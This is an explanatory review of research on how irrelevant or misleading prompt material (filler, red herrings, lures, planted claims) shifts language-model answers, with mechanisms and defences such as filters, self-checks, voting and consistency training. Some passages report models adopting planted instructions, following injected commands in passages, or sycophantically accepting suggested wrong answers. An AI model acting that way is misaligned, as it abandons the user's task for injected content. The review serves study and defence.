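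Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose slightly with size. In a separate experiment, where models were trained to imitate a mathematical optimisation procedure, more of the error also came from variance in larger models, but that task didn't involve answering questions.

None of these experiments tested irrelevant alternatives. The closest they came was varying the example questions that accompanied each GPQA and MMLU question, which the experimenters drew at random and changed between runs. The choice of examples shouldn't affect the answer, but the incoherence score combines the effect of that choice with the ordinary variation between runs. The study's method could therefore be used to measure errors caused by irrelevant material, but the study didn't measure them separately.

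Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the finding may be about difficulty rather than length. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the result trivial. The commenter argues that any agent makes more mistakes on harder tasks, but there is no reason for a consistent tendency towards a wrong goal to grow with difficulty, so the share of error due to mistakes must rise.

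This conclusion is premature, because a model can make the same mistake every time. If its accuracy on a question falls from 60% to 10% and it always gives the same wrong answer, squared-error incoherence falls from 0.60 to 0.10. For incoherence to rise on harder questions, either the wrong answers must become more scattered or the questions with scattered answers must account for more of the total error. The second could happen merely because some answer keys are wrong, though Hägele and colleagues assume that none are. A good model will "fail" a question with a wrong key in the same way every time, and such failures would make up a larger share of the errors on easy questions than on hard ones.

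Hägele and colleagues also tried to control for differences in difficulty between questions. For each question, they compared runs with more reasoning than the median to runs with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but incoherence was much higher in the longer runs. Critics have suggested that this is because a long argument can make more of the options look plausible, which would be a property of the question and not of the model.

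The comparison also relies on natural differences in reasoning length, so, like Gema and colleagues' natural method, it can't show that extra reasoning made the answers less consistent. When the experimenters instead raised the reasoning budget, incoherence on GPQA fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This is better evidence about cause, and it doesn't support the idea that a larger budget makes errors less consistent.

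In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objects mainly to calling this measure "incoherence". A model that almost never errs can score close to 1 if its few errors vary, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0. Yet readers may take a high score to mean that a model is confused or harmless. One of the paper's researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and another said they had revised their summary to clarify that the measure concerns only the make-up of the errors.

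Another LessWrong post, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the score also combines errors with different causes. For example, a model may lose track of information from early in a long prompt, or it may fail to look for information it needs. The post proposes repeating the early information just before the model decides, to see whether the error disappears, but reports no results. The same test would be useful for irrelevant material, since a long filler passage might change answers by putting the instructions further from the point where the model answers.

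### Filler, red herrings and lures compared

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from the different materials they added to the prompt.

| Material | Average accuracy | Same wrong answer each time? | Can we tell which questions will flip? | Same questions in different models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Usually changes little | Unknown | Mostly by testing the model itself | Hardly more than chance |
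| Red herring | Usually falls | Unclear | Weak clues only | Unknown |
| Lure | Usually falls | Usually the named answer | For some groups of questions | Unknown |

Gibberish filler favours no particular answer, so it isn't surprising that gains and losses roughly cancel. But Rodionov and colleagues' Shakespeare passages were also filler, and they consistently lowered accuracy on olympiad problems and shortened the models' reasoning. Gibberish also shortened reasoning in Zhang and colleagues' results. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 1,631 reasoning tokens with gibberish and 2,041 without it, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only 0.4 points. Olympiad problems need more working than most MMLU-Pro questions, so shortening the reasoning probably does more harm there. Filler may therefore systematically lower accuracy on tasks that require long reasoning, while it causes scattered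 changes on other tasks.

The direction of the effect is much more predictable for red herrings. They lowered accuracy in nearly every model tested on the economics problems, and they also lowered it on the logic puzzles. It is less clear whether a model repeats the same wrong answer, because Akimitsu's consistency score also counts repeated correct answers. The models' own difficulty ratings only weakly predicted which problems they would do worse on.

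Lures make the wrong answer itself predictable. When the true but misplaced statements in *MisleadQA* led models to a specific wrong value, that value was the lure about 95% of the time. Contrastive framing can also shift answers in one direction. For example, quoting the chance of failure made models' advice more cautious.

Predicting which answers a lure will change is harder. On *MisleadQA*, some groups of questions are at greater risk, such as those about people or things that share a name, but models still answer some questions in these groups correctly despite the lure.

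Whether the errors are unpredictable or systematic affects how well a second model can catch them. Gibberish changes the answers to different questions in different models, so the same filler will seldom mislead two models on the same question, and comparing their answers would reveal many of the errors. A lure suggests the same wrong answer to both models, so they may agree on it. Taking the majority answer from repeated runs of one model has a similar weakness, because a wrong answer that appears in most of the runs is the one selected.

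## Why does irrelevant material change the answer?

Irrelevant material seems to change answers through several mechanisms, none of which explains every case. The best evidence comes from small models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When researchers disabled particular internal components in these models, irrelevant text had less effect. For large reasoning models, researchers have mostly had to rely on what the models write, which can show where a wrong answer enters the reasoning but not what produced it inside the model.

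### Words that have already appeared

Language models give a higher score to words that have already appeared in the prompt, even when those words have nothing to do with the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named this contextual entrainment. They put a short context before a factual question and measured the change in a token's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability:

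Δ = logit(token, with context) − logit(token, without context)

A change of Δ multiplies the odds of that token against any token whose logit stays the same by *e*^Δ.

In Llama-3.1-8B, putting one random word before the question raised that word's logit by 4.0 on average. The word still rarely became the answer, because its average probability rose only from 0.03% to 0.35%. The probability of the correct answer fell from 38% to 34%, more than ten times the random word's gain, so copying that word can't account for most of the loss.

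A true fact about a similar subject also made the distracting word more likely, but it often helped the model. Without context, Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". After a sentence about the main language of Russia, it continued the prompt with "Spanish".

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the position the model is working on, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. They searched automatically for a small set of heads whose removal would widen the gap between the logits of the correct and distracting words. For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads.

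In one test, the experimenters falsely told the model that Germany's capital is Moscow and then asked for Nigeria's capital. Berlin was the model's second choice and Moscow its fourth. When the experimenters set the output of the 36 heads to zero, the two cities fell to 53rd and 68th. The effect also shrank on questions that hadn't been used to find the heads, while the model's performance on arithmetic, spelling and translation barely changed. This is causal evidence that the heads help raise the ranking of distracting words.

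The experiment that disabled attention heads is weaker evidence about wrong answers. On the capital-city questions, the correct city had an average rank of 1.00 with and without the distracting context, even before any heads were disabled. Disabling heads therefore lowered the score of an answer that was already losing and did not correct a mistake. The search also selected a different set of heads for each of the 15 kinds of fact. These sets ranged from 30 to 110 heads and overlapped only partly.

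The effect grows or shrinks with model size, depending on the context. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured it in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They fitted the power law Δ = *aN*ᵇ, where *N* is the number of parameters. The last column below converts each exponent into the effect of doubling a model's size.

| Context before "The capital of Germany is" | Exponent *b* | Change in Δ when size doubles |
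|---|---|---|
| False statement: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.33 | −20% |
| Related fact: "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | −0.135 | −9% |
| Unrelated fact: "The water is warm." | +0.09 | +7% |
| Random word: "Calculator." | +0.22 | +16% |

The logit shift from a false statement fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest, while the shift from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Both trends also appeared in a second model family, Pythia. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at rejecting statements that conflict with what they learned in training. They did not examine the attention heads, so this interpretation is untested.

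The trend also comes from older models without assistant training, and it may not hold for newer ones. Among the Qwen3 models tested on *MisleadQA*, the largest adopted false statements most often.

Entrainment does not easily explain why gibberish changes answers. The pseudo-words in Zhang and colleagues' tests shared little with any answer, so making a model more likely to repeat them would not favour one answer over another.

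### Attention drawn away from the question

Entrainment also doesn't explain why the correct answer's own logit falls. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" raises the score of "Computers", but it also lowers Berlin's logit by 1.1. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, investigated this second change in five open-weight models without assistant training, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They describe the following route:

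1. The model adds associated information to its representations of both "Germany" and "Computers". The irrelevant sentence doesn't damage the information about Germany.
2. Some heads copy content from the irrelevant sentence to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.
3. Heads in the middle layers that respond to possible answers, such as the names of cities, largely pass over the irrelevant sentence.
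4. Other heads, which the paper calls intrusion heads, shift some of their attention to the irrelevant sentence and contribute less support to "Berlin".

An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens in the prompt. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to Berlin's logit when it attends only to the question. If 40% of its attention goes to the irrelevant sentence, and that sentence contributes nothing for or against Berlin, the head adds only 0.6. Blocking its access to the sentence returns that attention to the question and multiplies the head's contribution by 1/(1 − 0.4), which brings it back to 1.0. Real heads are more complicated, but the measurements fit this explanation. The information that the intrusion heads took from the irrelevant sentence had almost no direct effect on Berlin's score, while their contribution from the question shrank.

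Kukreja and colleagues tested the idea by blocking about ten intrusion heads in each model, about 1% of its heads, from attending to the context. They chose the heads using simple factual questions, then blocked the same heads on four other benchmarks, covering arithmetic, questions about several documents, and medical research. This recovered 48.5% to 63.3% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text, or 57% on average. On factual questions, the models kept most of the benefit of a helpful sentence. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also read helpful context, recovered only 30.5% on average.

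A second intervention replaced the model's entire internal state at the last position in one layer with the state from a run without the irrelevant text, and recovered 97.6%. Such a large recovery is unsurprising, because the substituted state already contains the results of most of the computation towards the undisturbed answer. The result still suggests that the irrelevant text does little further harm after that layer.

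The four stages may not form a single chain. When the experimenters removed the copying heads' influence on the intrusion heads, the intrusion heads' attention hardly changed. Also, none of the twenty strongest intrusion heads was among the entrainment heads. Copying an irrelevant word and weakening the correct answer therefore seem to be largely separate effects of the same text.

This explanation fits gibberish better than entrainment does, because a passage doesn't need to mention an answer to take attention away from the question. It might explain some of the corrections too, if the answer that loses support is wrong. But nobody has tested whether intrusion heads predict which questions gibberish will flip. Blocking the heads leaves more than 40% of the lost accuracy unexplained, and none of the models tested had more than 8 billion parameters or was trained to reason at length.

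### Diversion during written reasoning

Anything a reasoning model takes from the prompt can influence the steps that follow. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared two kinds of cue that pointed to the same wrong option on 8,627 medical questions. The evidence cue was a false clinical claim, such as "Segment VIII is functionally integrated with the left hepatic ductal drainage system." The answer cue named the wrong option without giving a reason, as in "The correct answer is D."

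The first three numeric columns show how often each model chose the wrong option that the cues supported. The last two give the lure rate, which counts only questions the model answered correctly without a cue.

| Model | No cue | Evidence cue | Answer cue | Lure rate, evidence cue | Lure rate, answer cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% | 58.2% | 66.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% | 35.6% | 55.5% |
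| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% | 16.6% | 43.5% |

The bare answer misled all three models more often than the false evidence did, and the gap was widest for GPT-5.4. Random variation explains little of this. When the experimenters reran the 14-billion-parameter model on a subset of questions without a cue, it switched from the correct answer to the same wrong option only 5.2% of the time.

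Repetition of a letter can't be the whole explanation, because the source of the answer also mattered. When the prompt attributed the answer to an authority such as a clinical guideline, GPT-5.4 chose it 71 percentage points more often than without a cue. When the prompt attributed it to the patient, the increase was only 4 points. The questions differed between sources, but the effect was smaller for the patient than for an authority in all three models. When the prompt gave no source, GPT-5.4's increase was 53 points, perhaps partly because models, like people in conversation, treat what they are told as relevant.

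To find where the wrong answer entered the reasoning, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 pieces of reasoning, 20 for each cue, in which the 14-billion-parameter model had reached the wrong option without mentioning the cue. They cut each piece off after every fourth sentence, added the part before the cut to a prompt without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still tended to choose the wrong option, the influence must have come from the reasoning it had already written.

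With evidence cues, the model had to see the first 35% of a typical piece of reasoning before it chose the wrong option at least half the time. With answer cues, it had to see 72%. The printing problem suggests why. The solver can use a false claim that Plan B charges only 1p a page in the first multiplication. A remark that the correct answer is Plan B gives it nothing to calculate with, so the remark may have no visible effect until the conclusion.

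The cutting and resampling show that the written reasoning is biased towards the wrong option, but the difference in timing is less certain because the experimenters did not run the same test on reasoning written without a cue. A model may normally commit to an answer late, in which case the 72% could be weak evidence about answer cues.

The 40 examples are also unusual. In the question set they came from, 88% of the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning traces that ended in the suggested wrong answer mentioned the cue, as did 98% of gpt-oss-120b's. Anyone who could read the reasoning could therefore see the diversion in most cases. The final responses mentioned the cue less often, and OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5.4's full reasoning.

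### Different answers after similar reasoning

Sometimes a model's answer changes while most of its reasoning stays the same. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models documents that contradicted known facts. One prompt showed the model's earlier answer and then presented the document as a source the user had found. Another told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

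Across eight versions of six models, he found 71 pairs of responses in which the same model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. He removed phrases such as "the document says" and measured how similar the reasoning was with a program that converts each text to a list of numbers. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Pairs with opposite answers averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.140 for responses to different questions.

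In one pair, a document falsely described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Both times, it wrote that Seki had discovered a comet in 1965 and taught the guitar. The two pieces of reasoning scored 0.916.

High similarity doesn't show that the reasoning had no influence on the answer. When Claude accepted the document, it suggested that a second Tsutomu Seki might be a politician. When it rejected the document, it wrote that this didn't fit what it knew. The decisive difference is in those sentences, but they barely affect a score that also counts all the shared biography. Two solutions to the printing problem could also be almost identical except for the line that compares £22 with £28.

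The samples are also small, at 3 to 13 pairs per model version. Only GPT-4o's reasoning was reliably less similar when its answers differed, based on 12 pairs. Its reasoning contained specific facts under one prompt and expressions of uncertainty under the other. In the three versions that exposed separate reasoning text, that text differed more between opposite answers than the visible explanation did, mainly because of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

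Jeripity Venkata describes his evidence as correlational. The evidence also concerns contradictory documents under two different instructions, so some answers may have changed because the models were following those instructions.

### Familiar patterns and written steps

Mirzadeh and colleagues blamed distraction on models imitating familiar solutions instead of reasoning. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) produced both behaviours by training copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on differently written solutions to equations. One copy learned to write out the current equation after every operation. Another wrote the operations ("subtract 10 from both sides") without the resulting equations.

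The copy that wrote every equation solved 97.3% of the test problems, while the one that wrote only operations solved 58.7%, barely more than the 56.4% for a copy that gave the answer with no working. When the operations-only copy was right, its steps contained a mistake 16.6% of the time. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that this copy mostly recognised the answer from the overall form of the problem.

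The experimenters then sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. This doesn't change the solution, but a solver working step by step has to undo it. With a 30% chance of a replacement at each step, the copy that wrote every equation gave 190 correct answers, while the operations-only copy gave 428. Writing every equation was therefore more fragile, although it was more accurate without these replacements. The copy that did so depended so heavily on the latest equation that when the experimenters inserted one from a different problem, it tended to solve that problem instead.

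These results complicate the claim that pattern recognition makes models easy to distract, since the copy that relied on patterns handled the disturbance better. They also suggest how a red herring could produce a coherent but wrong solution. In the double-sided printing example, once a solver has written "300 sheets", it may never return to the 600 pages. But the experiments disturbed the model's own reasoning, not the prompt, so they did not test this directly.

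Larger models also depend heavily on their most recent steps. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B kept more than 75% of their accuracy on three benchmarks when they had access to only the prompt and a window of recent reasoning less than 15% as long as the full reasoning. Because they always had the full prompt, any red herring in it would have stayed available to them.

### Which explanations have causal support

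An explanation has causal support when experimenters change the proposed cause and the effect changes too. By that standard, the evidence is strongest for the smallest models.

| Explanation | Evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Entrainment heads raise words from the prompt | Causal | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Entrainment changes with model size | Correlational | Two families, up to 13 billion parameters |
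| Intrusion heads weaken the correct answer | Causal | Open-weight models, up to 8 billion parameters |
| Cues bias the written reasoning | Causal for the bias, suggestive for its timing | One 14-billion-parameter model |
| Answers change while reasoning stays similar | Correlational | Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Dependence on the latest written step | Causal for disturbed reasoning, untested for irrelevant prompts | One 1.5-billion-parameter model |

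None of these mechanisms readily explains the attraction effect. When Plan C is added to the printing problem, entrainment should make the words "Plan C" more likely, and diverted attention should weaken support for whichever plan the model would otherwise have chosen. Neither gives Plan B a particular advantage over Plan A. Researchers could investigate the effect by blocking the same heads while a model chooses from lists with and without a decoy, and could also try this in larger reasoning models such as gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public.

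## Do instructions, filters and self-checks work?

Removing irrelevant material from a prompt has worked better than telling a model to ignore it, but a filter may also delete information needed to solve the problem. Users can apply both methods without retraining the model. The same is true of other defences, such as asking the model to review its answer, taking a vote over repeated runs, or comparing the answers to different versions of a question.

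### Telling the model what to ignore

In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) tested an instruction and a filter on the same 200 prompts, using Llama-2-70B-chat, which is now an old model. Each prompt contained a factual question and a remark from the user that suggested a wrong answer, suggested the correct one or rejected the correct one.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
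|---|---|
| Question without the remark | 82.0% |
| Question with the remark | 62.8% |
| With the remark and an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| Model rewrites the prompt, then answers from the rewritten version | 80.3% |
| Model rewrites the prompt, then answers from both versions | 74.5% |

The instruction recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy, but it worked badly when the remark suggested a wrong answer, leaving accuracy at only 38%. On school arithmetic problems with an added sentence, telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences brought no consistent improvement.

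Prompts more elaborate than a plain instruction to ignore irrelevant material have also done little for some newer models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents, unrelated chat history or a close distractor (a misleading passage written for each question) to eleven benchmarks. They then tried Corpus-in-Context prompting, which is meant to help a model find and use information in a large body of text. The table shows average scores before and after they changed the prompt.

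| Model | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Close distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7 → 34.8 | 34.8 → 32.6 | 24.6 → 25.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.6 → 12.0 | 23.0 → 16.7 | 6.3 → 14.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.5 → 45.6 | 49.4 → 48.6 | 41.6 → 42.2 |

The one large gain, from 6.3 to 14.4, overstates the improvement. The scores are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest result, and almost all of the gain comes from a single tool-use test where the score rose from 0.8% to 3.5%. The smaller Qwen model also may not have been reasoning. With random documents, it scored 18.7% on competition mathematics problems, while its Thinking version scored 60.0% elsewhere in the same paper.

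Asking for a full explanation did not reduce the harm caused by the red herring in Akimitsu's economics problems.

### Making the model name the passages it relies on

Chain-of-defensive-thought makes a model state which parts of the prompt it will use before it answers. Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025), in *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*, designed it for prompts that contain several passages, such as search results. It changes an ordinary prompt in three ways:

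1. It numbers the passages.
2. It tells the model to identify the relevant passages, then the most reliable of those, meaning the ones that most of the others support.
3. It includes a few worked examples in which the answer follows a sentence naming the relevant and reliable passages by number.

They tested 18 models on 100 questions from each of two sets, with ten passages per question. In one test, the last passage was a fake that supported a wrong answer. The method raised average accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and reduced the share of responses that mentioned the wrong answer by 12.5 points. GPT-4o's accuracy on one set rose from 39% to 55%, but Claude 3 Sonnet's fell from 66% to 58%. The paper's most striking result, GPT-4o's improvement from 3% to 50%, comes from passages containing planted commands, a different problem from irrelevant material.

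Without a fake passage, the method raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. Search results usually include some passages that don't help with the question, so this small gain suggests that the method does little about ordinary irrelevant text. Its main benefit seems to come from comparing sources, which depends on most of them being right. If six of the ten passages repeated the same false claim, the instruction would make the model more likely to accept it. The model would also have nothing to compare in the main *MisleadQA* test, where each prompt contained a single statement.

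The drawback is a longer prompt and a slightly longer answer. None of the 18 models was trained to reason at length, so the benefit for reasoning models is unknown.

### Rewriting the prompt before answering

Weston and Sukhbaatar tested a filter called System 2 Attention, which calls the model twice. In the first call, the model copies out the useful part of the prompt, including the question, and leaves out opinions and irrelevant details. In the second, it answers using only the copy.

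In one example, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has three times as many, and Mary then adds 10 more. The prompt also says that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama-2-70B-chat used the number of books in an equation and concluded that Mary has 328 pieces of candy. With the filter, it dropped the sentence about Max and gave the correct answer, 25.

On the factual questions, the filter recovered 17.5 of the 19.2 points lost to the remarks. On arithmetic problems where the added sentence was about the same topic, it raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. Keeping the original prompt beside the rewritten one protects against lost information, but it reduced the gain on the factual questions by about a third because the remark was still in the model's input.

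Filtering also removes useful hints. With unfiltered prompts, the model did better when the user suggested the correct answer than when the user suggested nothing, and the filter removed this advantage. That loss is acceptable if the user is only guessing, but serious if the user knows the subject.

The extra call requires the most computation when the relevant text is long, because the model has to copy all of it. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes made copying errors, such as cutting off the end of a long poem, but they did not measure how often this happened.

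### How a filter can delete a needed condition

A filter has to judge what is relevant before anyone has solved the problem. Suppose we add two sentences to the printing problem:

> The printer cost £180. Head office prints the first 400 pages on its own machine at no charge.

A filter should delete the price of the printer but keep the sentence about head office. This sentence looks like background because it doesn't mention either plan, but it reduces the number of pages to pay for from 600 to 200. Plan A then costs £10 + 200 × 2p = £14 and Plan B costs £4 + 200 × 4p = £12, so the answer is Plan B. If the filter deletes that sentence, the model will choose Plan A, as in the original problem.

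If head office prints only the first 100 pages, the plans cost £20 and £24 for the remaining 500, so Plan A is cheaper with or without the sentence. The two versions differ by one number, but deleting the sentence changes the answer only in the earlier one. To distinguish them, the filter has to calculate that the plans cost the same at 300 pages, which is most of the work needed to solve the problem.

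A filter that keeps every sentence that could affect the calculation would often keep red herrings, because many of them fit that description. A stricter filter would remove more red herrings, but also more of the conditions needed to solve the problem.

Even a low rate of false deletions can cancel a filter's benefit. Suppose one prompt in five contains a red herring as harmful as Akimitsu's, which lowered accuracy from 58.7% to 46.4%, and a filter removes every one. Average accuracy rises by 12.3 × 0.2 = 2.5 points. If the filter also deletes a needed condition from 4.2% of all prompts, and each deletion makes the answer wrong, accuracy falls by the same amount, 58.7 × 0.042 = 2.5 points.

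Lee and colleagues found little benefit from three newer methods of managing a prompt: repeatedly revising the instructions, keeping an external memory, and organising the context as a playbook. They report that these methods often removed only part of the distracting material and sometimes discarded information the task needed, but they give no rate for either failure. A developer could measure how often a filter discards needed information by running it on problems in which every sentence is necessary and counting the sentences it deletes.

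### Filtering long prompts

A filter that removes most of the distractors may help little, even if it deletes nothing useful. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) placed a passage containing the answer among distractors in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Some were close distractors, in this case Wikipedia passages that were related to the question but did not contain its answer. The rest were random passages or repeated filler.

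The first few close distractors did the most harm. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy as their share rose from zero to 100%, and 58% of that loss occurred by the time the share reached 10%.

Gao and colleagues explain this by the competition for attention. Suppose a token in a close distractor attracts *r* times as much attention as a token in a weak one. In a long prompt, the attention left for the passage with the answer is then roughly

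attention(*p*) / attention(0) ≈ 1 / (1 + *p*(*r* − 1))

where *p* is the share of distractors that are close. In the attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses to find information, the average measurement corresponds to an *r* of about 340. By this formula, cutting the share of close distractors from 80% to 10% raises attention to the right passage from 0.4% to only 2.9% of its level with none. These figures are only a guide, because *r* fell from about 3,000 to 60 as the share of close distractors rose.

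The experimenters then compared two filters on prompts that started at 131,000 tokens. One removed only close distractors and the other removed only random passages. In each case, the type being removed began as 80% of the total. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount with both filters until the prompts were down to 47,000 tokens, so the improvement came mainly from making the prompts shorter. The filter that removed close distractors did better only at the last step, 27,000 tokens, where close distractors made up 3% of its prompts and 97% of the other filter's.

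They therefore recommend keeping close distractors out in the first place, for example with a stricter search. But a stricter search may also miss the passage with the answer. The experiment avoided this problem because the experimenters knew which passage to keep. Both models in the filtering test were small, non-reasoning models.

Sharpening Llama-3.1-8B's attention, so that the highest-scoring tokens received more of it, did not help either. Accuracy fell at every proportion of close distractors tested. The experimenters suggest that the model had learned to work with the original attention setting.

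### Asking the model to check its answer

Self-reflection, in which a model reviews its own answer before giving it, helped some models but not others resist planted content. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Zhaohui Wang (2026) gave models false facts, preferences, instructions or personas to see whether they would adopt them. One planted preference was to recommend Python over other programming languages. To test self-reflection, Wang prompted the models to verify that their answers hadn't adopted any planted preference or instruction.

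| Model | Adopted planted content, no check | With self-reflection | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55% | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 75% | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 80% | 20 |

The apparent harm to Claude Sonnet 4 is a change from 14 to 16 of 20 responses, which could be chance. Gemini's improvement, from 20 to 11, is harder to attribute to chance. The larger sample for GPT-4o-mini may contain less information than it seems to, because it consists of four scenarios repeated 25 times at temperature zero. A rate of exactly 75% would result if the model adopted the planted content every time in three scenarios and never in the fourth.

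A planted preference also differs from an irrelevant alternative. A programming question may contain nothing that contradicts an instruction to recommend Python, whereas a model can check Plan A's price by redoing the arithmetic. Self-reflection might therefore work better on the printing problem.

A separate experiment ran the check in a new call that did not see the planted content. This reduced adoption by 20% to 79% in eight models, with a median of 36.5%, again with 20 runs per condition. The baselines differed between the two experiments, so the two kinds of check can't be compared directly. But Rodionov and colleagues' results also suggest that checking works better without the irrelevant content, since an instruction to check everything again helped more once they had removed Shakespeare's plays from the prompt.

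A fresh check requires another call, and someone must decide what to include in it. That can be easy when the planted content is separate from the question, as in a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). But a red herring is part of the problem, so it would have to be filtered out before the new call, with the same risk of deleting a needed condition.

### Voting over repeated runs

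Another defence is to run the same prompt several times and take the most common answer. This helps when the model is usually right and makes things worse when it is usually wrong. With two possible answers and five independent runs, if *p* is the chance of a correct answer in one run, the chance that the majority is correct is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Correct in one run | Correct after a vote of five |
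|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.40 | 0.32 |

Suppose irrelevant material lowers the chance of a correct answer in a single run from 0.90 to 0.70. Majority voting across runs reduces the loss from 20 points to about 15. If a lure instead lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.40, voting increases the loss from 20 points to 36.5, because most runs now tend to give a wrong answer.

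With more than two options, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across several options. Voting is therefore more promising when error incoherence is high than when the model keeps repeating one mistake.

Yanjie He's *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 findings from economics and social science. It asked the models what effect a policy had, using five prompts and ten runs per prompt. Taking a majority vote over the ten runs raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models repeated their mistakes across runs. If they had been right 79.6% of the time on every question, with independent errors, a vote of ten would have been right about 97% of the time.

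The models were reliably right on some questions and reliably wrong on others. They were right only 39% of the time on one of the hardest, about a real experiment in which fining parents for collecting children late from daycare led to more lateness. Voting raised accuracy from 69% to 71.9% on surprising findings where the model had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change.

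Changing the prompt raised accuracy much more than voting did. The models were 95.5% accurate when asked to think step by step and list causes and confounders (other factors that could explain the result), compared with 80.8% when asked a plain question. Voting over ten runs also takes roughly ten times as much compute as a single run, though a step-by-step answer takes more than a short one too.

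### Comparing answers across framings

Voting repeats the same prompt, so every run contains the same lure. A cross-framing check instead runs the question with and without the irrelevant alternative. In the printing problem, one version includes "I think it's Plan B" and the other leaves it out. If the answers differ, the check flags the question, and a person or a more careful model can review it.

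One of the five prompts in the policy study included a false claim that analysts agreed the policy had no effect. On the questions with three possible answers, accuracy was 34.2% with this claim and 72.0% with the plain question. The answer must therefore have changed on at least 37.8% of these questions, and a cross-framing check would have flagged every change. It would have missed questions where the model gave the same wrong answer both times, which could be up to 28% of the total. Yanjie He compared the prompts to measure the effect of the false claim and did not test the comparison as a defence.

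The check needs at least two calls, and some flags will be false alarms. In the paraphrased advice scenarios of Zhang, Cui and their co-authors, repeating one version changed the recommendation about a fifth as often as switching between the gain and loss versions, so about a fifth of the flags might have come from chance. Running each version five times and comparing the majority answers would reduce false alarms where the model has a clear preference, but it takes ten calls. The experiment didn't test whether flagging changes in advice led to better decisions, so the practical benefit of the check remains uncertain.

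A disagreement doesn't show which answer is right, because the added remark may have corrected a mistake. Someone who is certain that a sentence is irrelevant can delete it, so the check is most useful for sentences whose relevance is unclear. The check can also catch a filter's mistakes. If a filter deletes the sentence saying that head office prints the first 400 pages, a model that calculates correctly will choose Plan B from the full prompt and Plan A from the filtered one, and a person who reads the deleted sentence can see that Plan B is right.

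## Can training make models ignore irrelevant material?

Training can make models less sensitive to irrelevant material, but most gains so far are on material similar to what the models were trained on. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 27B to give the same answer with and without a user's suggestion. After training, the model chose the suggested wrong answer on 20.5% of questions, down from 32.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved less, from 14.0% to 10.8%. The training has to target the problem, since ordinary assistant training made some models' answers less stable when the prompt contained gibberish.

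### Training on the model's own answers

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt with irrelevant cues as it responds to the clean prompt. The output version has three steps:

1. Ask the model the clean question and record its response.
2. Add an irrelevant cue, such as "I think it's Plan B."
3. Train the model to give the recorded response to the altered question.

For the printing problem, the model learns to reproduce the full solution it gave to the clean prompt, ending in Plan A, even when the user names Plan B. Since the training target is the model's own solution, nobody has to write an example answer.

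The activation version works on the model's internal state before it starts to respond. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. The experimenters record them for the clean prompt, then train the model to produce similar ones for the altered prompt by minimising

loss = average over *l* and *t* of ‖*h*ₗₜ(altered) − *h*ₗₜ(clean)‖²

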